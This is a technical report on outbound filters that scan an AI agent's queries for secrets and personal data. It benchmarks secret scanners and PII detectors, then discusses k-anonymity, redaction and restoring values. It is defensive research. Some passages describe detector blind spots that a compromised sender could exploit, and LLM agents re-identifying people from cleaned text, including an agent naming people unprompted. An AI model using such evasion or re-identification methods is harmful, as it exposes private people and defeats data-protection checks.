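A regular expression for finding keys has to detect where a key ends as well as where it starts. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) found boundary faults that the scanners' own tests had missed. Developers usually test a new rule on one or two sample keys, nearly always in quotation marks. Mishra used a program to generate keys from each rule's regular expression and place them in twelve settings, including a quoted value, a configuration file, a function call, a list and a web address. The program recorded whether the rule for that type of key detected it, only another rule did, or none did. A rule is faulty if its result changes between settings, because the text is still a key in all of them.

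One of the three scanners, GitHub Autopilot, is Mishra's own. Its rules caught at least 99.7% of the keys in most settings, but only 52% when the keys ended in a hyphen. Five rules ended with a test for a word boundary, the point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no such boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so these rules don't match a quoted key that ends in a hyphen. About one in 64 keys for SendGrid, an email service, ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed all of these. Its entropy test was meant to catch what the rules missed, but it skipped strings containing full stops, and every SendGrid key has two.

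Mishra found a different fault in Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner. For six of the nine key types it detected, Gitleaks accepts a key only if one of a few permitted characters, or the end of the text, comes next. Mishra tried sixteen common endings, and Gitleaks rejected eight:

- comma
- closing round bracket
- closing square bracket
- closing curly bracket
- ampersand
- slash
- angle bracket
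- question mark

Gitleaks therefore finds an AWS key ID in quotation marks but misses the same ID when a bracket follows it, as in a function call. It also misses a key in the middle of a web address, where an ampersand usually follows it. These rules should also miss a key at the end of a sentence, because a full stop isn't one of the characters they allow after a key. This seldom matters in source code, but it could matter when an agent writes a request for help in sentences.

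TruffleHog worked with every setting, but it recognised only six of the ten key types in Mishra's comparison of the scanners. Mishra ran all three on the same 400 keys, 40 of each type, and 700 harmless items (500 lines of real code and 200 strings that only looked like keys).

| Scanner | Keys found (of 400) | False alarms (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Autopilot | 400 | 17 |
| Gitleaks | 320 or 360 | 0 |
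| TruffleHog | 240 | 0 |

Gitleaks has two results because Mishra made the 400 keys in two ways. In the first set, the JSON Web Tokens, a common type of login token, were random characters in roughly the right shape. Gitleaks checks the tokens' inner structure, so it correctly did not flag them. In the second set, the tokens had the right structure, and Gitleaks found them all.

TruffleHog also scored low partly because the test put each key in its own file. TruffleHog looks for credentials that belong together, such as an AWS key ID and its secret key. In a separate test, it found 66.7% of the keys when each stood alone, 83.3% when each had its partner, and all of them when a file held several. In realistic settings files, with imports, comments and unrelated values, it found 82.8%. It found AWS key IDs only when they came with their secret keys, and then it found all of them. The hospital's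 query has the secret key without the ID, so TruffleHog would probably miss the key.

Mishra draws no ranking from these numbers, although they favour Mishra's own tool. Each scanner found either all 40 keys of a type or none, so testing more than one key per type adds no information, and the comparison rests on ten observations rather than 400. The widest gap is between GitHub Autopilot and TruffleHog. Autopilot found four types that TruffleHog missed, and TruffleHog found none that Autopilot missed. If the two were equally good, a split this one-sided would still occur one time in eight (p = 0.125).

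The scanners' ranking also depended on the test material. On the 700 harmless items, only GitHub Autopilot raised false alarms. On real code from three outside projects, it raised the fewest, with 10 compared with 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog. Mishra used 2024 releases of Gitleaks and TruffleHog, with TruffleHog's live tests switched off, so current versions may do better.

### Passwords in commands

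The published evidence closest to an agent's query is a November 2026 study by the security company Apiiro, which looked at the same Claude Code settings files as GitGuardian. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it can save the exact command, including any password, to a settings file. Many developers then published that file with their code. Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies and found 1,379 different secrets in 1,122 of them. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database.

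Apiiro then ran the two best-known scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and 215 were flagged by neither, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Each scanner alone missed over 40% of the files, and the two together missed 19%. The share of secrets they missed may well be higher, because a file counts as flagged even if the scanner finds only one of several secrets in it. The total also excludes any secrets that Apiiro itself overlooked.

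Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro on why scanners miss some passwords. Scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` or `mysql -p` is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". The hospital's query contains a password like this, so both scanners would probably miss harbour-lamp. Agents routinely write such commands, and when one fails, they would naturally quote it to ask for help.

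A filter can avoid some of this by blocking whole files. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends a rule that rejects this settings file by name and a scan for tokens in everything else. On an outbound filter, the same rule would block the file as an attachment, along with any passwords in it that scanners don't recognise. The rule wouldn't help if the agent copied a line from the file into its message.

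### Web applications

Two studies by the same researcher tested scanners on the code that live web applications send to a visitor's browser. Both evaluate the researcher's own tool, SecretSifter, on applications from a single organisation. In the first, *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) used a language model and manual review to collect 194 credentials from 113 applications, then checked how many of them each of nine scanners found. SecretSifter found 77.8% and TruffleHog, the best of the others, found 36.6%. All nine missed 27 of the credentials, which only the manual review had found. Three of the 194 were user names with passwords, and only SecretSifter found those.

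For the second study, Gorijala used 198 values. SecretSifter found 79.8% of them and TruffleHog found 35.9%. Forty of the values are not secrets by themselves, but an attacker would need them to use a stolen secret. Gorijala says some of SecretSifter's rules were written with knowledge of the credentials in this organisation's applications, so it would probably find a smaller share elsewhere.

The second study doesn't independently confirm the first, because the other eight scanners have identical counts in both, including false alarms. Yet Gorijala writes in the first paper that four of them had six extra rules for the organisation's most common credential types, and in the second that all ran as shipped. The two accounts can't both be right, and the discrepancy matters because the extra rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129 credentials. An organisation that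 writes rules for its own key formats may therefore gain more than by changing scanners.

### Language models as judges

A language model can use the text around a string to judge whether the string is a secret. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 strings that 761 regular expressions had picked out of public code. People had checked each string and found 15,084 real secrets. The model was given each string with a 200-character window of the surrounding code and had to classify it as secret or harmless. After training on 24,000 examples, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, missed 37 of 1,500 secrets and wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings, a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 99.7%.

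The precision is so high partly because half of the test strings were secrets. If π is the share of secrets among the candidates, r is recall and f is the share of harmless strings that the model flags, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

With r at 97.5% and f at 4/1,500, or 0.27%, precision falls as secrets become rarer:

| Secrets among the candidates | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test) | 99.7% |
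| 1 in 6.5 (SecretBench as a whole) | 98.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% |

Secrets are probably much rarer in an agent's ordinary queries than in SecretBench, but finding out which row applies would require labelling a sample of real queries. The last two rows are also uncertain because f is estimated from only four false alarms.

The recall figure has limits too. The model receives only strings that a regular expression has already found, so it misses any secret the expressions miss. Passwords made up 150 of the 15,084 secrets, about 1%. In one verdict that Rahman and colleagues present as correct, the model classified the password "password", written into a login function, as harmless because it lacked the randomness of a real secret. The model might well classify harbour-lamp as harmless for the same reason.

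Rahman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which did fairly well when given a few examples, without extra training. But a sender that uses a remote model to check for secrets has to send those secrets across the trust boundary. The small model can run on the sender's side, taking about 0.19 seconds per candidate on one high-end consumer graphics card.

Biringa and Kul report the same recall, 97.5%, for a different task. They used an older model, GPT-2, to turn each CredData credential into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network to sort these into eight types, such as passwords and private keys. They describe no category for harmless strings, so the figure measures how well the network sorts credentials that someone has already found. They compare it with the recall of ordinary scanners, such as 24.4% for Gitleaks and 38.1% for detect-secrets, but those scanners had to find the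 credentials among 19 million lines of code.

### The cost of false alarms

When a scanner checks source code, a developer reads each warning and dismisses the wrong ones. An outbound filter usually has no such reviewer, so it either changes the text automatically, which can spoil the question, or holds the query until somebody has time to look at it. In Gorijala's first study, a scanner called SecretFinder found 63 real credentials and raised 1,402 false alarms, about 22 per credential. Many of the false alarms were build fingerprints and internal identifiers. Queries about broken software are full of such strings, and the receiving agent may need them. If the filter removes a commit hash, the receiving agent can't tell which version of the program failed.

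One compromise is to search some parts of a conversation more strictly than others. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes this design for a product that records what AI applications do. In text that the model writes, the software looks only for high-confidence patterns, such as known key formats. In tool arguments, tool results and system prompts, it also removes whatever follows PASSWORD=, TOKEN= and similar words. This broader search would raise many false alarms in the model's text, because a model explaining how to set a password will often write PASSWORD= followed by an invented value. By default, the software leaves users' own messages alone to avoid damaging text they pasted in on purpose.

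This product redacts the records that an application exports. An outbound filter with the same settings would miss the password harbour-lamp if the hospital's agent wrote its question as ordinary text, because only the high-confidence pass applies there. The broader pass would apply if the agent sent the same words as the argument of a tool call, and could catch the password. The filter should choose the pass based on what the text looks like, and apply the broader one to any command line, log or configuration that the agent quotes, even in the middle of a sentence. It should do the same for users' messages, because the conversation history also goes to the receiver.

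## Finding personal data

A secret scanner would leave Dana Whitfield's name in the hospital's query, because a name doesn't give access to anything. Personal data needs other detectors, and how well they work depends mostly on how regular the data is. A program can check a card number by arithmetic, but it can recognise a name only from examples of other names and sentences. The phrase about the only cardiologist in Oban is harder still to detect, because it can identify a person without naming anyone. Very little of the evidence on these detectors comes from agents' queries. Much of it comes from medicine, where researchers have spent two decades on programs that strip identifiers from patients' notes.

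### Numbers with check digits

Regular expressions find email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers much as they find keys, but many harmless numbers have the same format. A card number usually has sixteen digits, and so do some order numbers. A filter can tell many of them apart by checking the last digit, which in a card number is calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors.

The calculation is the Luhn check. Starting from the right, double every second digit and subtract 9 from any result above 9. Then add up all the digits, doubled or not. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use to test payment software, has one 4 and fifteen 1s. Doubling turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, and the other eight 1s stay as they are:

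8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30

The number passes. With a 2 as its last digit, the total would be 31 and it would fail.

About one random number in ten also passes the check, so the filter has to look at nearby words too. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) defines twelve types of identifier in detail. Under its definitions, the test number counts as a card number after "my credit card number is" but not after "your order number is". A number that someone presents as a card number counts even if it fails the check. This is sensible for an outbound filter, because a person who mistypes one digit still discloses the other fifteen. The check can't be applied to a fragment such as "my credit card number ends in 4327".

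The hospital's staff numbers, such as EMP-20417, have no check digit, and no general tool has a rule for them. The hospital can write a rule that matches the letters EMP, a hyphen and five digits in a minute.

Only part of the personal data in ordinary prose has a fixed format that a pattern can match. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) found that patterns alone caught 25.7% of the identifiers in nursing notes from intensive care, where realistic fakes had replaced the real identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that regular expressions found 57.4% of the identifiers in real notes from a children's cancer department, with a precision of 96.4%. The share found probably depends on how many of the identifiers are dates and record numbers rather than names.

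### Names and places

Named-entity recognition marks the words in a text that name people, places or organisations. A model learns to do this from sentences that people have labelled by hand, then classifies new words by their form and the words around them. Microsoft's Presidio combines such a model with regular expressions. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) describes Presidio's default English set-up, in which the model comes from spaCy, a general language-processing library. Other built-in recognisers search for email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers, bank account numbers, US social security numbers and dates.

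In the hospital's query, Presidio would probably mark "Dana Whitfield" as a person and "Oban" as a place. It would miss "EMP-20417" unless the hospital added a custom rule, and it would not mark "the only cardiologist".

A general model also marks many words that identify nobody. On the children's cancer notes, spaCy and regular expressions together found 77.3% of the identifiers, but only 34.4% of their detections were right, because the model mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for names. Burkin used a clinical model with all of Presidio's recognisers and got 89.7% recall but only 4.9% precision. Switching off spaCy's model and the recognisers for web addresses and US licence numbers raised precision to 55.0% and lowered recall by two points. Questions about software carry the same risk, because some products, such as the build tool Jenkins and the database Cassandra, share their names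 with people. If a filter replaces "Cassandra" with [PERSON_1], a coding agent can't do much with a question about why a Cassandra cluster won't start.

Presidio does worst on the most sensitive data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal data. Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, but 7% of the most sensitive, such as religion, health and criminal offences. This is partly because a detector can't identify a type of data, such as religion, if it has no recogniser for it.

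Models trained on one institution's text also do worse on another's. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a de-identification program that found 88% of the identifiers in Stanford notes and 77% in notes from elsewhere. Burkin cites a more extreme case, in which a model trained on one collection of notes found 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while older tools that look up names in dictionaries found 97%.

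### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels text

A token classifier labels each token, which is a word or part of a word. The best-known recent one is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for anyone to download. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so an organisation can run it on the sender's side of the trust boundary. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how it works.

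The model has eight categories:

- names of private people
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web and IP addresses
- dates
- account numbers
- secrets

Each category has four labels, for a token that begins an item, continues it, ends it or is the whole item. Another label for background text brings the total to 33. The model processes the text once and gives each token a score for every label. If the name Dana Whitfield is split into the tokens "Dana", "Whit" and "field", the correct labels are begin, continue and end.

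A second program compares whole sequences of labels and picks the valid sequence with the best total score, because choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately could produce an invalid sequence, such as an item that continues without having begun. Six settings add a bonus or a penalty for steps such as starting an item or staying in background text, and the owner can adjust them as one would a threshold. Making it easier to start an item raises recall but also produces more false alarms.

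The owner can't add a category this way, because new categories require further training. GLiNER, another family of detectors, takes the names of categories along with the text, so a hospital could include "staff number" as a category. This is slower, because the common versions process the names again with every text.

OpenAI's announcement reports that Privacy Filter reached 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic collection in six languages, after OpenAI had corrected some of the labels by rule. OpenAI then used GPT-5.4 to review the items that the filter had flagged but the collection had not. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as real personal data, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 classifications that they checked. No longer counting these items as errors raised precision to 96.79%. OpenAI tried the same for items that the filter had missed,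 but the reviewers agreed with only 85% of those classifications, so it left those labels unchanged.

The model card also describes harder tests, all on synthetic text. One measures how much the model relies on an explanation next to the value:

| Position of the clue | Example | Recall, all categories | Recall, phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the value | This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571 | 86.3% | 91.9% |
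| After the value | 442 222 47571 is my home landline number. | 70.5% | 57.4% |
| None | 442 222 47571 | 58.4% | 31.8% |

This matters for agents, because log lines, table rows and tool arguments often contain bare values.

In the reasoning test, the text first defines "marigold" as a stand-in for an account number and gives its value much later. Recall falls as the distance between the two grows. OpenAI suspects that the training data had too few such cases. The model's design must also contribute, because each of its eight layers lets a token draw on only the 128 tokens to either side, so nothing more than 1,024 tokens away can affect a token's scores.

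In languages outside PII-Masking-300k, recall ranged from 80.1% for Hausa to 93.1% for Portuguese. In adversarial tests that disguised the data, recall was 67.4% when digits were written as words ("two six eight") and 63.1% with odd spacing. Replacing the dots in an address with "[dot]" hid very little, and recall was 97.6%. An honest sender will sometimes produce such formats by accident, for instance when it quotes a phone call transcript, and a compromised sender can choose the format that best evades detection.

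### One model, very different scores

*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026), published the day after the release, reported far lower recall at the default settings, at 10% on web pages and 38% on health records. Steele is head of AI at Tonic.ai, which sells a competing redaction product, Tonic Textual. The test used more than 500 documents of the kind Tonic's customers process. Textual scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on F1, which combines precision and recall, but it had an advantage because it was trained on similar data.

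Two tests of Privacy Filter come from academics with no product to sell. Uppala, at Florida State University, ran it on 32 benchmarks. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on real notes from a hospital in Antwerp.

| Tester | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PII-Masking-300k (synthetic) | 94.0% | 98.0% |
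| OpenAI | SPY (synthetic medical and legal questions) | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| Uppala | AI4Privacy (synthetic) | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Uppala | SPY, medical questions only | 32.4% | 81.8% |
| Uppala | Synthetic financial documents | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Hellemans and colleagues | Real Dutch hospital notes | not given | 72.1% |
| Steele | Health records | 77–85% | 38% |
| Steele | Web pages | 77–85% | 10% |

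The testers scored detections differently. OpenAI and Steele scored each token, Hellemans and colleagues scored each character, and Uppala counted a detection as correct only if it started and ended in exactly the right place. Uppala's method therefore gives lower figures than the others for the same output.

A larger part of the disagreement is about what counts as personal data. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to find the details of private people and ignore those of companies. On a tea company's contact page, one of Steele's examples, the filter found the employee's name and phone number but not the email address orders@brightmeadowtea.co.uk. Steele counts this as a miss, but under OpenAI's definition it isn't one. Web pages contain many such addresses, so a test that counts them as personal data will show low recall however well the filter finds private people's details.

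SPY has the opposite rule and labels only details about the person who wrote the question, so correctly detecting anyone else's name counts as a false alarm. This explains how Steele can describe Privacy Filter as cautious while Uppala finds that it flags too much. Steele adds that the model card calls the default settings conservative, but the card says only that users can adjust them.

Hsu and Berlin measured how much a detector's score depends on how personal data is defined. They scored the same output from their own detector against two sets of labels for the same texts. For social security numbers, recall was 92.3% under their labels and 23.7% under the original ones. The original labels included many bare numbers that nothing in the text identified as social security numbers. The same collection also labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number.

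Definitions can't explain all of these results. In Steele's call-centre example, an agent asks about "a Visa ending in 4427", and Privacy Filter found nothing. Such phrases are common in real calls but rare in synthetic training data. Uppala also found that the model almost never recognised people's names in Farsi and Ukrainian encyclopedia text, where F1 was 0.04 and 0.03. It was 0.40 in English, so passing over public figures isn't the only cause. Steele's 38% recall on health records is harder to assess because Tonic hasn't published the documents. Recall was nearly twice as high on the Antwerp notes, but in another Dutch set, 100 notes from a general practice, Privacy Filter deleted 11.46% of the text that identified nobody. A model that Hellemans and colleagues had trained on local hospital notes deleted 0.29%.

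Changing a detector's settings is a poor way to catch missed items. Steele tried 30 combinations on four short examples, and the most aggressive ones found 14 of the 15 labelled items. But they also produced five times as many detections as the default and marked words such as "our" and "please" as people's names. Further training works better. OpenAI raised F1 on SPY from 54.5% to 96.2% by training on a tenth of that collection's training examples, though much of the gain probably comes from the model learning SPY's unusual rule. Uppala found that an older multilingual model outperformed Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled English examples, or 100 in French, German or Spanish. For a hospital group with its own kinds of query, training on a few hundred labelled examples may matter more than which detector it chooses.

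### Asking a language model

A general language model can also detect personal data. In Burkin's program, Gemma 4 26B reads each note in pieces of 2,000 characters that overlap by 200, and returns a list of identifiers with their types. Ordinary code then searches the note for each listed item and discards any it can't find, which removes items the model invented or reworded. If any part of the program fails, it returns nothing instead of a partly cleaned note. The model runs on a single graphics card and takes about 0.4 seconds per note.

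Burkin compared the methods on the notes used for development, which contain 844 identifiers:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Clinical entity recognition | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Language model and clinical entity recognition | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The clinical recogniser mostly added place names that the language model had missed. On notes that Burkin had set aside for the final test, all three methods combined missed 10 of 889 identifiers (98.9% recall), at a precision of about 54%. Leaving out the clinical recogniser raised precision to 83.2% and lowered recall to 96.5%. An outbound filter could reasonably use either version, depending on how much it matters if removing too much text spoils a question.

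When Burkin had the model check its own list for false alarms, the results got much worse. The model dropped about a quarter of the real identifiers from the list, and precision rose by only three points.

Vats and colleagues found the same ranking on their synthetic records. F1 was 0.195 for Presidio, 0.320 for GLiNER, 0.512 for Privacy Filter, 0.597 for GPT-4.1 and 0.636 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two large models did best on the most sensitive items, finding 74% and 77% of them. They were also good at finding partial mentions such as initials, while Presidio found 2% of these. But both models run on their makers' servers, which is as much of a problem for personal data as for secrets.

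A small local model avoids this, though its size affects how well it works. Hellemans and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, run locally, caught 84.2% of the identifying text in the hospital notes and 60.8% in the general practice notes. Processing 300 hospital notes took three hours and ten minutes. Their own classifier took 18 seconds on the same hardware and caught 98.9%.

The sender in this report's standard example is a language model, and detectors may perform differently on text that a model wrote. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the reasoning that six models write before they answer. Average recall was 41% for simple rules, 56% for GLiNER2 and 85% for Claude Opus as a judge. On the output of one model, DeepSeek-R1, the simple rules did best and Opus scored only 0.26 on a version of F1 that gives more weight to sensitive data. Reasoning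 traces aren't queries, but the result is a reason to test a detector on text from the agent it will filter.

### Text that names nobody

Even if a perfect detector removes the name and staff number from the hospital's query, the coding agent still reads that the export fails for "the only cardiologist at our Oban clinic". Anyone who sees this can find the cardiologist on the clinic's website and learn that the record is Dana Whitfield's. Hiding the place name as well makes the search longer, but the receiver probably knows which hospital group is its customer and can check which of the group's clinics have just one cardiologist.

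The k that Li, Yu and Hirschberg estimated for queries comes from k-anonymity, a standard from the study of published databases. The publisher lists the details that an outsider could look up, such as job and place of work, and groups the records that share the same combination of them. The database is k-anonymous if every group contains at least k people. Applied to a query, the rule means that the details in it must together fit at least k people. The earlier example of the hospital group's 4,000 employees, with two more combinations added, gives:

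| What the query discloses | Employees who fit |
|---|---|
| a doctor | 400 |
| a cardiologist | 12 |
| a doctor at the Oban clinic | 5 |
| the only cardiologist at some clinic of the group | 3 |
| a cardiologist at the Oban clinic | 1 |

A minimum k of 5 would rule out the last two rows. The word "only" is also a detail, because it narrows the 12 cardiologists to 3 without giving a place. Combining details narrows a group surprisingly fast. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's 2000 estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population.

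Applying k-anonymity to free text is difficult. A database has a fixed set of columns, but any phrase in a query may be something an outsider can look up, such as a conference talk, a broken wrist or a rare breed of dog. The number of people a query could describe also depends on what the receiver already knows. And a large group doesn't protect its members if the query says something that is true of all of them. For example, a message that all five doctors at the Oban clinic are under investigation reveals this about each doctor without naming any of them.

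The hospital can accurately count how many of its own employees match the phrase because it has a staff directory. A local model could turn the phrase into a search for cardiologists in Oban, and the filter could hold back the query if the search found fewer than five people. This would not work for patients' relatives, suppliers or anyone else who isn't in a database the filter can search.

### Identifying people from cleaned text

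According to Wen and Li's summary, the 2023 paper *Beyond Memorization*, by Robin Staab and colleagues, found that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues scattered over several comments. Inferring these attributes doesn't by itself reveal the writer's name. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues used models as attackers and found that they could also recover a few of the phrases removed from chat requests.

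Agents with web search can then find the name. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI with the identifying details removed. In January 2026, Li examined 24 that mentioned specific research projects and identified 6 of the interviewees by matching the projects to published papers. Wen and Li later searched all 1,250 and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is probably the most realistic figure available for cleaned text from ordinary people. It is incomplete, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities and Wen and Li could count only the matches they confirmed.

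To get a complete count, Wen and Li built 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A language model wrote each interview from facts on those pages, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The researchers then asked a model to identify the speaker in each interview, using up to ten web searches. The five best set-ups identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without searching, three models identified the right person in 15% to 28%, using only what they had learned in training.

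The attack is more practical because the models' confidence ratings help identify which names are correct. Across six set-ups, between 18% and 45% of the names the models proposed were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of those they marked as high confidence. An attacker could process thousands of texts and keep only the high-confidence names.

Wen and Li then ran Presidio over 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve set-ups had correctly identified the speaker. The set-ups' average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a number of years, which contain few names to remove.

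These numbers overstate the danger to an average person. Everyone in the set had a public presence online, and a model had already identified the people in the 143 interviews. Reviewers had also removed the names before Presidio ran, so the test measures only what Presidio adds to that step. An interview is about 800 words long, much longer than the hospital's query, though an agent that resends its conversation history will soon reach that length.

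Wen and Li used the same experiment to build a detector for indirect identifiers. They recorded what the attacking models searched for and which phrases led them to the right person, then trained a small local model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to mark such phrases in new text. Deleting the marked phrases removed 2.64% of the characters and lowered the attackers' average accuracy to 35.1%, a much larger drop than Presidio achieved. But about a third of the attempts still succeeded, and the researchers haven't measured how much the deletions would harm an answer.

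A receiver may also identify someone without meaning to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of sources, one anonymous and one with names, and asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 connected the anonymous person to the right name in 16 of 20 cases without being asked. The coding agent could likewise identify the Oban cardiologist while looking for the fault in the export, and then write the name into its logs.

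Ko and colleagues also repeated two famous cases from the 2000s. One used film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Given two of a person's ratings, with the dates and scores slightly wrong, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases. The specialised method from the original attack succeeded in 56.0% to 60.2% of cases, and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%. The other case used search histories that AOL had released. The researchers chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access identified 10 of the people. Neither experiment required special training or a custom program, which used to be the main obstacle for attackers.

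### Whether cleaning creates false confidence

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) call this kind of filtering "a misplaced sense of safety". They argue that it removes words but leaves enough meaning for a motivated attacker to work out the rest, and that people who trust it may share more than they otherwise would. More than half of the 31 papers they reviewed on protecting prompts did not discuss any limitations. All 11 public tools they examined offered protection for general chatbot use, whatever the setting. They did not measure whether people share more, so that claim is plausible but untested.

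Ganesh and colleagues accept that, for some users, an imperfect filter is better than none. In one of their invented examples, a person wants help with casual emails and would simply prefer not to share unnecessary details. They consider removing names sufficient for that person.

Removing names still helps protect stored text, because most of what an AI provider logs will never be targeted by a motivated attacker. If the filter has removed Dana Whitfield's name from a query, a search of the logs for that name finds nothing, and an employee who scrolls past the query doesn't learn it. Someone who steals the logs can still identify people, but has to pay for each attempt. The fastest of Wen and Li's five best set-ups took 41 seconds per interview. At that rate, a million stored prompts would take about 475 days of running time. A thief could divide the work among many agents, but would still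 have to pay for it. The protection is much weaker for someone an attacker has already singled out, because one search costs next to nothing, and it will shrink for everybody as models become cheaper.

OpenAI warns against treating its Privacy Filter as an anonymisation tool. Doing so could give false confidence to the people who decide what an agent may read. A hospital that believes its filter makes text anonymous may give the agent access to patients' notes it would otherwise have withheld, and each note can contain dozens of phrases like the one about the cardiologist.

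## Replacing what was found

Once a detector has marked an item, the filter has to remove it or replace it. The choice affects how much the receiver can still infer about the item and how well it can answer. Items that the detector missed reach the receiver unchanged either way.

The table shows six methods applied to the hospital's query. It leaves out the AWS key and gives the results for a detector that found everything else, including the phrase about the cardiologist.

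| Method | What the coding agent receives | What it can still learn and do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The export for (, ) fails. I ran PGPASSWORD= psql -h . | Learns very little, and may blame the missing password or host |
| Placeholder | The export for [PERSON_1] ([ID_1], [ROLE_1]) fails. I ran PGPASSWORD=[SECRET_1] psql -h [HOST_1]. | Learns the type of each value, and can write a corrected command |
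| Surrogate | The export for Ruth Calder (EMP-58830, a nurse at our Leeds clinic) fails. I ran PGPASSWORD=copper-finch psql -h srv2.example. | Can answer normally, but may rely on a false detail |
| Generalise | The export for a doctor in Scotland (ID: three letters, a hyphen, five digits) fails. I ran psql with a password on an internal host. | Learns which group the person belongs to, and can spot a fault in the ID format |
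| Rephrase | Why might a psql export of a single staff record fail? | Learns the task, and can give general advice |
| Add noise | Th% export fo7 DaQa WhitfKeld (EMP-2w41z … PGPASSWORD=haXbou4-lam& … | Learns much of every value, and has to guess what the command was |

Unlike the other methods, placeholders and surrogates let the filter keep a table of what it replaced and put the real values back into the answer. Rephrasing leaves no such table, so a local model has to work out how the answer applies to the original question.

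A placeholder also hides any clue inside the value. In *Why LLMs Hate Fake Data*, the security company Attic Security describes masking network addresses and domain names before sending incident reports to Claude. Claude normally flags a user who logs in from the Netherlands and then from Russia, but masking replaced the two addresses with arbitrary ones that didn't show they were in different countries. Masking also changed the fake domain miicrosoft.com to domain-external-005.net, which removed the misspelling that showed it was fake.

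A filter can avoid some of this by adding a general description to the label, such as [ID_1: three letters, hyphen, five digits] for the staff number. A label that gives only the type is still of some use. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) masked names, dates and places in court cases with typed labels, random characters or XXXX, and had three models predict whether the court had found a human rights violation. Typed labels lowered the models' scores slightly less than the other two masks did, though no mask lowered a score by more than three points out of 100.

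### How OVHcloud's proxy restores values

The OVHcloud engineer who wrote about redacting prompts built a proxy called Pookie, which the company described in November 2026. It sits between a user's AI tool and the model provider. OVHcloud's *Redact secrets from LLM prompts* explains the steps:

1. Pookie finds a sensitive value in the outgoing request and computes a fingerprint from the value and a secret key.
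2. It builds a label from the value's type and the fingerprint. A private IP address might become `__PK_PRIVIP_fe44bc609bf6__`.
3. It stores the label and the encrypted value in a table, and sends the request with the label in it.
4. When the answer arrives, it looks up each label in the table and puts the real value back.

Each distinct value gets its own label, which stays the same wherever the value appears. The engineer's earlier cleaning script turned every private address into <PRIVATE_IP>, so the model couldn't tell two servers apart. If the hospital's export works on db8.internal and fails on db7.internal, a coding agent that sees both as [HOST] can't compare them.

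The secret key prevents guessing, as it does for the fingerprints of stored passwords. If the label for EMP-20417 were made without a key, a receiver could test all 100,000 possible staff numbers against it.

The table is a target because it collects the secrets of everyone who uses the proxy. Pookie's entries expire after 72 hours by default, so that somebody who stops work on Friday can continue on Monday. Each user also has a separate section of the table. Without this, a malicious provider could copy one user's label into another user's answer, and the proxy would replace the label with the first user's password.

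Pookie blocks a request if detection fails or the table is unavailable. But if it can't restore a label in an answer, it leaves the label visible and raises an alert, since a strange label does less damage than a leaked password. Restoring values takes under 200 microseconds for 99% of the pieces in which an answer arrives.

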